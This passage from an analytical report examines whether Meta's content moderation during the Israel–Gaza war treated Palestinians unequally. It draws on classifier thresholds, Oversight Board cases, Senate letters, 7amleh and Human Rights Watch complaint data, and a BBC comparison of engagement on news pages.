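Meta announced another change on 13 October. It lowered the threshold at which its software stops recommending content that might break the rules, according to Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023). Lincoln Daily News reported that this applied across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The change reduces a post's distribution without removing it.

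Only for the comment filter is there evidence that Meta deliberately set a lower threshold for Palestinians than for Israelis.

### What a lower cut-off does

In an invented example, a classifier gives 100 comments a score of 0.9, 300 a score of 0.6 and 1,000 a score of 0.3. The scores are accurate, so 90 per cent of the comments at 0.9 break the rules, as do 60 per cent of those at 0.6 and 30 per cent of those at 0.3.

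| Cut-off | Comments hidden | Violations among them | Innocent comments among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 40% | 400 | 270 | 130 |
| 25% | 1,400 | 570 | 830 |

Lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 per cent hides 300 more violations and 700 more innocent comments. At the lowest setting, most hidden comments are innocent.

Nashif objects that Meta does not enforce the same rules for everybody. The example supports him even though its classifier is unbiased, because Meta requires less evidence to apply the same written rule to Palestinians. Meta leaves a comment that scores 0.3 visible if its author is in Israel and hides it if its author is in the West Bank, although it is equally likely to break the rules in both places. If both places produced this same set of comments, Meta would hide 130 innocent ones from Israel and 830 from the Palestinian territories.

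Meta's defence also has some force. At the 40 per cent cut-off, 300 violations stay visible, and their targets still have to read them. Ynetnews mentions Hamas supporters taunting Israelis over the dead and the kidnapped. If one territory produces more violations than another, the same cut-off will usually leave more abuse visible from that territory, and a lower one can even this out. But Meta then treats writers less equally, because innocent Palestinians lose comments over what other people nearby have posted.

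The defence also has a gap, because a surge in abuse explains why Meta wanted to hide more comments but does not strengthen the evidence against each one. If the scores are accurate, they already reflect how common violations are, so a comment that scores 0.3 is equally likely to break the rules however many worse comments surround it.

How Meta counted the violations also matters. At the time, it was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments. If the counts came from its classifiers, they could have missed a lot of hostile Hebrew comments and made the Palestinian territories look worse by comparison.

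The size of the effect depends on the invented numbers. If very few real comments scored between 25 and 40 per cent, lowering the threshold from 40 to 25 per cent would have hidden very few more. Meta has the real distribution of scores but has not published it.

It is also generous to assume that the scores are accurate. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic, as BSR had suspected in 2022. Suppose that only 10 per cent of the comments scored at 0.3 break the rules. The lowest cut-off then hides 370 violations and 1,030 innocent comments, so nearly three-quarters of the hidden comments are innocent.

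But poor accuracy in a dialect could also make a classifier's scores too low. A classifier that did not recognise Palestinian insults might give a score of 0.3 to comments of which 60 per cent break the rules. A lower cut-off would then partly correct the classifier's mistake.

Earlier evidence points more towards scores that are too high. BSR found that Meta over-moderated Arabic in 2021. Warren's letter also cites internal documents in which Facebook's engineers found that, of the Arabic content the company's systems automatically removed for promoting terrorism, the systems had mislabelled more than three-quarters. Those findings concern older systems, and the engineers were studying a different rule, so the findings cannot show how the comment filter behaved in October 2023.

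### The Oversight Board's two cases

In December 2023 the Oversight Board decided two urgent cases about automated removals, one of a post about Palestinian suffering and one of a post about Israeli suffering. It chose them because they were representative of the appeals it was receiving from the region.

The Palestinian case concerned an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's software removed it as graphic content and then automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers had "a high confidence level" that it broke the rules. The lowered threshold may not have caused this removal, since an error made with high confidence would also occur at a stricter threshold. Meta later said it could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule forbade. Even if it did, Meta said, the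 post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. The Board noted that Meta's automated systems did not appear able to make that exception.

In the Israeli case, a Facebook user had posted a video from 7 October of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta's software removed it because it matched a copy in a bank of banned videos, so a lower classifier threshold does not explain this removal either. The Board accepted that the removal followed Meta's rule at the time but said that Meta should have relaxed the rule sooner. From about 20 October, Meta allowed such videos only from accounts in a programme that guarantees selected users extra human review. It extended the permission to all users on 16 November.

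The Board overturned both removals and approved the warning screens, but objected to Meta excluding the restored videos from recommendations. It acknowledged that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but said that safety concerns did not justify "erring on the side of removing graphic content" that raises awareness of possible war crimes. Meta said it would take no further action on the hostage video because it had already restored the post and the Board had made no recommendations.

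These decisions are good evidence that Meta over-moderated posts about the war, but two cases cannot show whether it removed permitted posts from one side more often than the other.

### Senator Warren's questions

Warren tried to get the figures that could show this. She wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 14 December 2023, and 7amleh and other organisations endorsed her letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023). Among dozens of other questions, she asked how many Arabic posts from Palestine Meta had removed since 7 October and what share of all such posts this was (The Intercept, 2023).

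Meta replied on 29 January 2024 with six pages that contained little new information, according to The Intercept's *Meta Refuses to Answer Questions on Gaza Censorship* (2024). It disclosed that it had deleted or put warnings on more than 2.2 million Hebrew and Arabic items in the nine days after 7 October. Like the earlier figure of 795,000, this total combines the two languages, so it can't be used to judge bias. Meta also admitted lowering the confidence level at which it acts automatically. But it did not acknowledge that the level was lower for the Palestinian territories, and Warren and Senator Bernie Sanders complained about this omission in a follow-up letter of 25 March, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024).

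The senators now asked Meta to list every time in the past five years it had changed a threshold for a particular nation or occupied territory, with the level, the dates, the reason and the number of posts affected. They also asked what percentage of Arabic posts from Palestine Meta had wrongly removed and then reinstated. With those answers, outsiders could begin to replace the invented numbers above with real ones. Because Meta has not provided them, the public has to take its claim of equal treatment on trust, though its failure to answer is not evidence of discrimination.

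Meta called its threshold changes temporary, but it had not restored the removal thresholds by 11 December 2023, according to the Oversight Board. A year later the BBC published internal documents on stricter moderation of Palestinians' comments on Instagram, apparently the same change that the Journal had reported. An engineer had warned that the change might be "introducing a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change and called it a necessary response to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories, according to Silicon UK's *Facebook ‘Restricted’ Palestinian News Content*. Meta said it had since reversed the measures but did not say when, so the stricter setting may have lasted a few weeks or more than a year.

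## What the records of removals and shadowbanning show

Meta has not published its error rates, so the longest public record of its mistakes comes from users' complaints. For 7amleh's June 2026 study of "platformicide", Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University and his team analysed 3,520 complaints that 7or received between January 2021 and December 2025. The complaints divide almost equally between Facebook and Instagram, and nearly half came from activists, journalists and media outlets.

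The researchers recorded who complained, what penalty Meta imposed, which rule it applied and how it answered any appeal from 7amleh. When Meta did not name a rule, they tried to infer one from the post, but they could still identify a rule in only 1,144 cases. Most users sent only a screenshot of the penalty, or no screenshot at all. Only 620 complaints included the disputed post, which an outsider would need to judge whether Meta was right.

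Suspensions made up 34 per cent of the cases, restrictions on accounts 30 per cent and removals of single posts 25 per cent. Cristiano concludes that Meta mostly penalises accounts rather than posts. But people have more reason to report a lost account than a deleted comment, so suspensions would probably be overrepresented in the complaints anyway.

The DOI policy accounted for 654 of the 1,144 cases with an identifiable rule, or 57 per cent. In one case, Meta removed a journalist's post that quoted Naim Qassem, the leader of Hezbollah, in quotation marks and under his name. Meta later restored it. Another journalist lost the right to broadcast live for 90 days after citing a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about the last moments of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Meta reversed only 16 per cent of the DOI decisions, compared with 26 per cent of all decisions in the study, either because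 it made fewer mistakes under this policy or because it was less willing to admit them.

Some of the study's judgements are hard to follow. Cristiano writes that only 20 of 465 media-outlet cases under the DOI policy gave enough grounds for applying it, but elsewhere he counts only 102 such cases.

7amleh appealed 2,828 of the decisions. Meta did not answer 1,355 of the appeals, or 48 per cent, and upheld its decision in 664, often without naming a rule. It reversed about 926. The study's tables imply that several hundred of these reversals came without a reply, when Meta restored the post or account but did not write back. In another 273 cases Meta replied that the account was "active and unrestricted", though some of those users were still complaining publicly about restrictions.

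The study has no comparison group. Cristiano acknowledges that the complainants selected themselves, and that the data show how often users reported wrongful moderation, not whether Palestinians were more likely than other people to suffer it. He still describes the censorship as systematic and intentional, but the complaints can't establish either. They do document many mistakes that Meta corrected, and one case suggests how mistakes could affect one group more than others without Meta choosing to target it. Meta suspended an Israeli anti-Zionist activist's account after Israeli users shared his profile and urged others to report it.

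### Before and after 7 October

Cristiano argues that Meta's moderation became less accurate once the war began. His figures, with the monthly averages and the shares of answered appeals calculated from his totals, give a mixed picture:

| Measure | Before 7 October 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per month | 58 | 60 |
| Appeals that Meta answered | 41% | 68% |
| Answers admitting a wrongful removal | 2% | 34% |
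| Complaints that ended in a reversal | 24% | 30% |
| DOI share of cases with an identifiable rule | 63% | 48% |

The admissions rose most, from 14 to 248. They also rose steeply as a share of Meta's answers to appeals, so the growth in the number of answers explains little of the increase.

A change in how Meta replied explains more of the reported rise in restorations, from 2.2 to 44.2 per cent. The study bases those figures on the 347 reversals that came with a clear reply, 17 from before the war and 330 from after it began. The reversal rates imply that Meta reversed roughly 460 decisions before the war and 470 after, so the figures leave out nearly two-thirds of the reversals, most of them from before the war. Meta may have begun to confirm its reversals in writing, or 7amleh may have begun to keep better records of the replies.

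The rise from 24 to 30 per cent in the share of all complaints that ended in a reversal is more reliable. 7amleh appealed about 89 per cent of complaints before the war and 68 per cent afterwards, so it may have become more selective about which ones it appealed. Greater selectivity would raise its success rate on appeal, but could not raise the share of all complaints reversed. The increase in that share is modest, and it could mean that Meta made more mistakes, Meta became readier to correct them, or users submitted stronger cases. Cristiano attributes it to the lowered thresholds. The timing is consistent with this, but the complaints do not record which decisions a lower threshold caused.

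The researchers also assessed for themselves cases in which Meta had replied clearly. They judged 21 per cent of the earlier decisions unfair and 52 per cent of the later ones. Better evidence probably accounts for part of the rise in unfair judgements too, because the share they could not assess fell from 74 to 43 per cent, while the share they judged fair stayed at 6 per cent.

The fall in the DOI share counts against the argument that Meta used the policy more heavily during the war, though not conclusively, because the researchers could identify a rule in only 28 per cent of the later cases, down from 36 per cent.

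### The missing surge in complaints

An average of 60 complaints a month seems impossible to reconcile with what 7amleh told CJR in November 2023, that it had received more than 1,400 reports in the seven weeks since the attack. CJR presented these reports as claims of unjustified moderation.

Most of the 1,400 reports were probably not about censorship on Meta's platforms, which is what Cristiano studied. At the start of that month, 7amleh had counted 1,009 violations, of which 598 were hate speech, incitement or harassment and 411 were censorship. Only 283 of the 1,009 concerned censorship on Meta's platforms. IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, had published a figure of 701 violations for the period to 18 October, so the 1,400 appears to be a later count from the same running total. If the mix stayed the same, about 390 of the 1,400 reports concerned censorship on Meta's platforms.

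That is still far more than 60 a month, because 60 is an average and complaints peaked early. Qadaan's *Hashtag Palestine 2023*, also published by 7amleh, counted 924 censorship cases across all platforms in the last quarter of 2023, compared with between 207 and 272 in each earlier quarter. 7amleh recorded 1,551 cases in the war's first year, about 1,070 of them (69 per cent) on Facebook and Instagram. If these are the same cases as Cristiano's, complaints about Meta's platforms averaged about 90 a month in that year and about 35 a month in the next 14 months. 7amleh's *419 Violations Against Palestinian Digital Rights* (2024), a bulletin for October 2024, lists only 66 censorship cases on all platforms. The pre-war average includes the burst of complaints in May 2021.

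The two sets of figures are compatible. Complaints surged when the war began, but people post more about a war while it is happening, and more of them hear about organisations that collect complaints, so complaints would have surged even if Meta's error rate had stayed the same.

### "Shaheed" as a test of the rules

If Meta's written rules cause many of the errors, changing a rule should reduce them. Meta's decision in July 2024 to stop treating every use of "shaheed" ("martyr") as praise is a small test of this.

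Cristiano found 17 complaints involving the word, and his team judged that Meta had been wrong in 12 of them. One concerned a farewell to Sameh Aqtash, who was shot dead near his home in the West Bank in February 2023 and had no ties to any group Meta had designated. All 17 date from before July 2024, and Cristiano reports no more through the end of 2025. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven in that period, or perhaps three or four given the general fall in complaints.

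This is decent evidence that the rule itself was causing errors, and that Meta could stop them by rewriting it. However, the numbers are tiny, and the count of zero is doubtful. The study describes a Ramallah News post about the funeral of a man killed in Nablus in April 2025. The post called him a martyr, and Meta removed it and then restored it. The researchers may have decided that the word was not the reason for the removal, but they do not explain how they could tell.

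In July 2024, Meta tightened a different rule and began removing more posts that attacked "Zionists" where it judged the word to be a stand-in for Jews or Israelis. 7amleh objects that this shields a political ideology from criticism. In one case from November 2025, an Israeli activist lost his account after reposting a video of the Israeli historian Ilan Pappé arguing for equal citizenship. But the study contains only 12 complaints under the hate speech rule from the period after 7 October, down from 66 before it. If the new rule caused many wrongful removals, few of them were reported to 7amleh.

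### Human Rights Watch's 1,050 cases

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch used its Instagram, X and TikTok accounts to ask in English, Arabic and Hebrew for examples of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports by email. It discarded those with too little evidence and those where it could not confirm that the post was peaceful, which left 1,050 cases from more than 60 countries. The content supported Palestinians in 1,049 of these cases and Israel in one.

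That ratio is weak evidence about Meta, because the followers of a human rights organisation are not a cross-section of Instagram users, and supporters of Israel may have been less inclined to write in. Human Rights Watch warned that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, although it also called the censorship "systemic and global". Its researchers looked for enough context to assess each post before counting it, which is an advantage over 7amleh's study.

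The DOI policy dominates in Cristiano's study, but in the cases collected by Human Rights Watch, Meta most often cited its rule against spam, including for comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". Most of those posts were in English and came from supporters around the world. Software may flag comments as spam when thousands of people paste the same slogan under popular posts, whatever the slogan is. This is a guess, but it would explain why the spam rule affected supporters abroad more than news outlets in Ramallah.

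Other errors are harder to excuse. In all the cases Human Rights Watch reviewed where Meta had cited its nudity rule, the images showed dead Palestinians who were clothed. Human Rights Watch also had more than 100 screenshots of Instagram removing reposted videos, including some from Al Jazeera and Vice News, that reported on hostage footage released by Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Meta said in December that its teams were considering the context of such images and could make exceptions for newsworthy ones. Its reply to the findings as a whole was general, citing its human rights responsibility and the principles behind its "immediate crisis response measures" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Cristiano's study includes Meta's answers to individual appeals but no response to the study's findings.

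### What users can know about shadowbanning

Several hundred people told Human Rights Watch that Meta had shadowbanned them. Some had good evidence, such as screenshots of their view counts before and after they began posting about Palestine, or searches in which their accounts no longer appeared. Many others relied on what Human Rights Watch called a "hunch".

Even good evidence of shadowbanning is usually incomplete. A user can see that a story reached 3,000 people but not how many it would have reached if Meta had treated it normally. Views also fall when followers lose interest, when more people are posting, or when Instagram changes its ranking for everyone. A missing search result is better evidence because other people can repeat the search, but it doesn't show what happens in feeds.

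In Cristiano's data, shadowbanning complaints rose from 2 before the war to 56 after it began. He calls the increase significant but warns that the practice is hard to detect. Part of the increase may come from a change in how cases were labelled, since the study counts "reduced distribution" separately and those cases fell from 57 to 38. Together the two categories rose from 59 to 94, a much smaller increase. Cristiano also suggests that shadowbanning explains Meta's "active and unrestricted" replies, which he says became more common during the war, but his table shows that they fell slightly, from 10 to 9.4 per cent of appeals.

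The evidence for one of the 58 cases is much stronger than for the rest. A Palestinian activist with nearly 70,000 followers was getting very few views on stories, and Meta restored the account's reach after an appeal. In some of the other cases the study describes, the evidence is little more than the gap between an account's follower count and its view count.

On 18 October 2023, Meta said it had fixed a bug that had significantly reduced the reach of Instagram stories, which disappear after a day, when they reshared other people's posts or videos. This fits 7amleh's observation that influencers who shared news from other pages were getting low views on their stories. Even if the software ignored the subject of posts, such a bug would affect people posting about Gaza more than most users, because many of them were resharing footage from people who were there. But the bug cannot explain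 everything, since Human Rights Watch kept receiving reports of shadowbanning after the fix.

7amleh's *Erased and Suppressed* (2024) contains 20 testimonies from Palestinian journalists, influencers and media outlets. Adnan Barq, a journalist from Jerusalem with 285,000 Instagram followers, said that his stories averaged between 20,000 and 30,000 views before the war and between 3,000 and 7,000 afterwards. Instagram barred him from broadcasting live on the morning of 7 October, before he had posted anything about the attack. It later stopped him from publishing joint posts with other users. A Meta employee he contacted in January 2024 replied that Meta had disabled the feature because of "content wrongfully removed from your account".

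The email shows how one wrong decision can lead to another. Meta removed a post by mistake, the removal counted against Barq, and he lost a feature he used for publishing the stories of people in Gaza. But the email concerned only that feature, not the fall in his story views, which he considered the real censorship.

Some other complaints date from well before the war. Dooz, a local news site with a million Facebook followers, said Meta penalised it in 2019 for a sentence it had published in 2014, and that its audience never recovered. Ramallah News said it had hired ten people to check posts that might get it into trouble, which its owner called "the harshest form of self-censorship". Aqeel Awawdeh, a journalist, said he replaced risky words with ones the software would not recognise, until the story was no longer the one he wanted to tell. Counts of removals do not include this self-censorship,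 because the posts were never published in their original form.

7amleh has collected similar testimony from users of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. 7amleh's October 2025 report draws on testimonies from 15 users and interviews with employees of both companies. Users described repeated or prolonged restrictions, and most said they censored themselves for fear of losing job opportunities or having their accounts restricted. Employees said they had complained to senior managers about double standards as early as October 2023. The problem seems to extend beyond Meta, but 15 testimonies are too few to show how common it is on LinkedIn.

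### The BBC's comparison of news pages

In December 2024 BBC journalists published a comparison between groups, which the collections of complaints lack. *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* compares engagement (comments, reactions and shares) on news organisations' Facebook pages in the year before the Hamas attack and the year after it. The analysis covered more than 100,000 posts, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Speaks With BBC News About How Meta Restricts News* (2024).

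| Pages | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| 20 Palestinian outlets in Gaza and the West Bank | down 77% |
| 20 Israeli outlets | up nearly 37% |
| 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere | up nearly 100% |

Engagement with the third group of pages, which included Sky News Arabia and Al Jazeera, roughly doubled, so Arabic speakers were plainly not losing interest in the war. If Facebook's software were simply bad at Arabic, these pages should have lost engagement too. The drop was specific to outlets in the Palestinian territories.

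Engagement is an indirect measure of visibility, because people can see a post without reacting to it. But Palestine TV, which has 5.8 million followers, gave the BBC its own figures for how many people saw its posts, and these had fallen by 60 per cent. At least for that channel, the problem was lower reach and not just a less responsive audience.

Several things besides suppression could have contributed to the 77 per cent fall in engagement. Qadaan records at least eight internet blackouts in Gaza by the end of 2023, when people without a connection could not comment on the news. The blackouts would have hurt local outlets more than Al Jazeera. They are unlikely to explain most of the fall, though, unless people in Gaza had provided most of the engagement, and some of the best-known pages operate from the West Bank. The war also made reporting far more dangerous, and outlets that published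 less, or more graphic footage, would have lost engagement. The BBC's article does not separate these effects.

According to 7amleh, Meta had also changed the default setting for users in the region so that only friends could comment on their public posts and, on some pages, allowed comments only from people who had followed the page for at least 24 hours. These limits probably reduced engagement, but if they applied to Israelis as well, they do not explain why engagement with Israeli outlets rose.

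Meta told the BBC that it had been open about its "temporary product and policy measures" of October 2023. It said it had struggled to balance free speech with American sanctions on Hamas and Meta's own ban on the group. It also said that pages posting exclusively about the war were more likely to lose engagement. Meta admitted making mistakes but called any suggestion of deliberate suppression "unequivocally false".

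This reply largely accepts the effect but denies a motive. The Israeli pages also posted heavily about the war, so the subject alone does not explain the gap. If pages lost reach for posting only about the war, the measure would have affected newsrooms in Gaza most, because they had little else to report.
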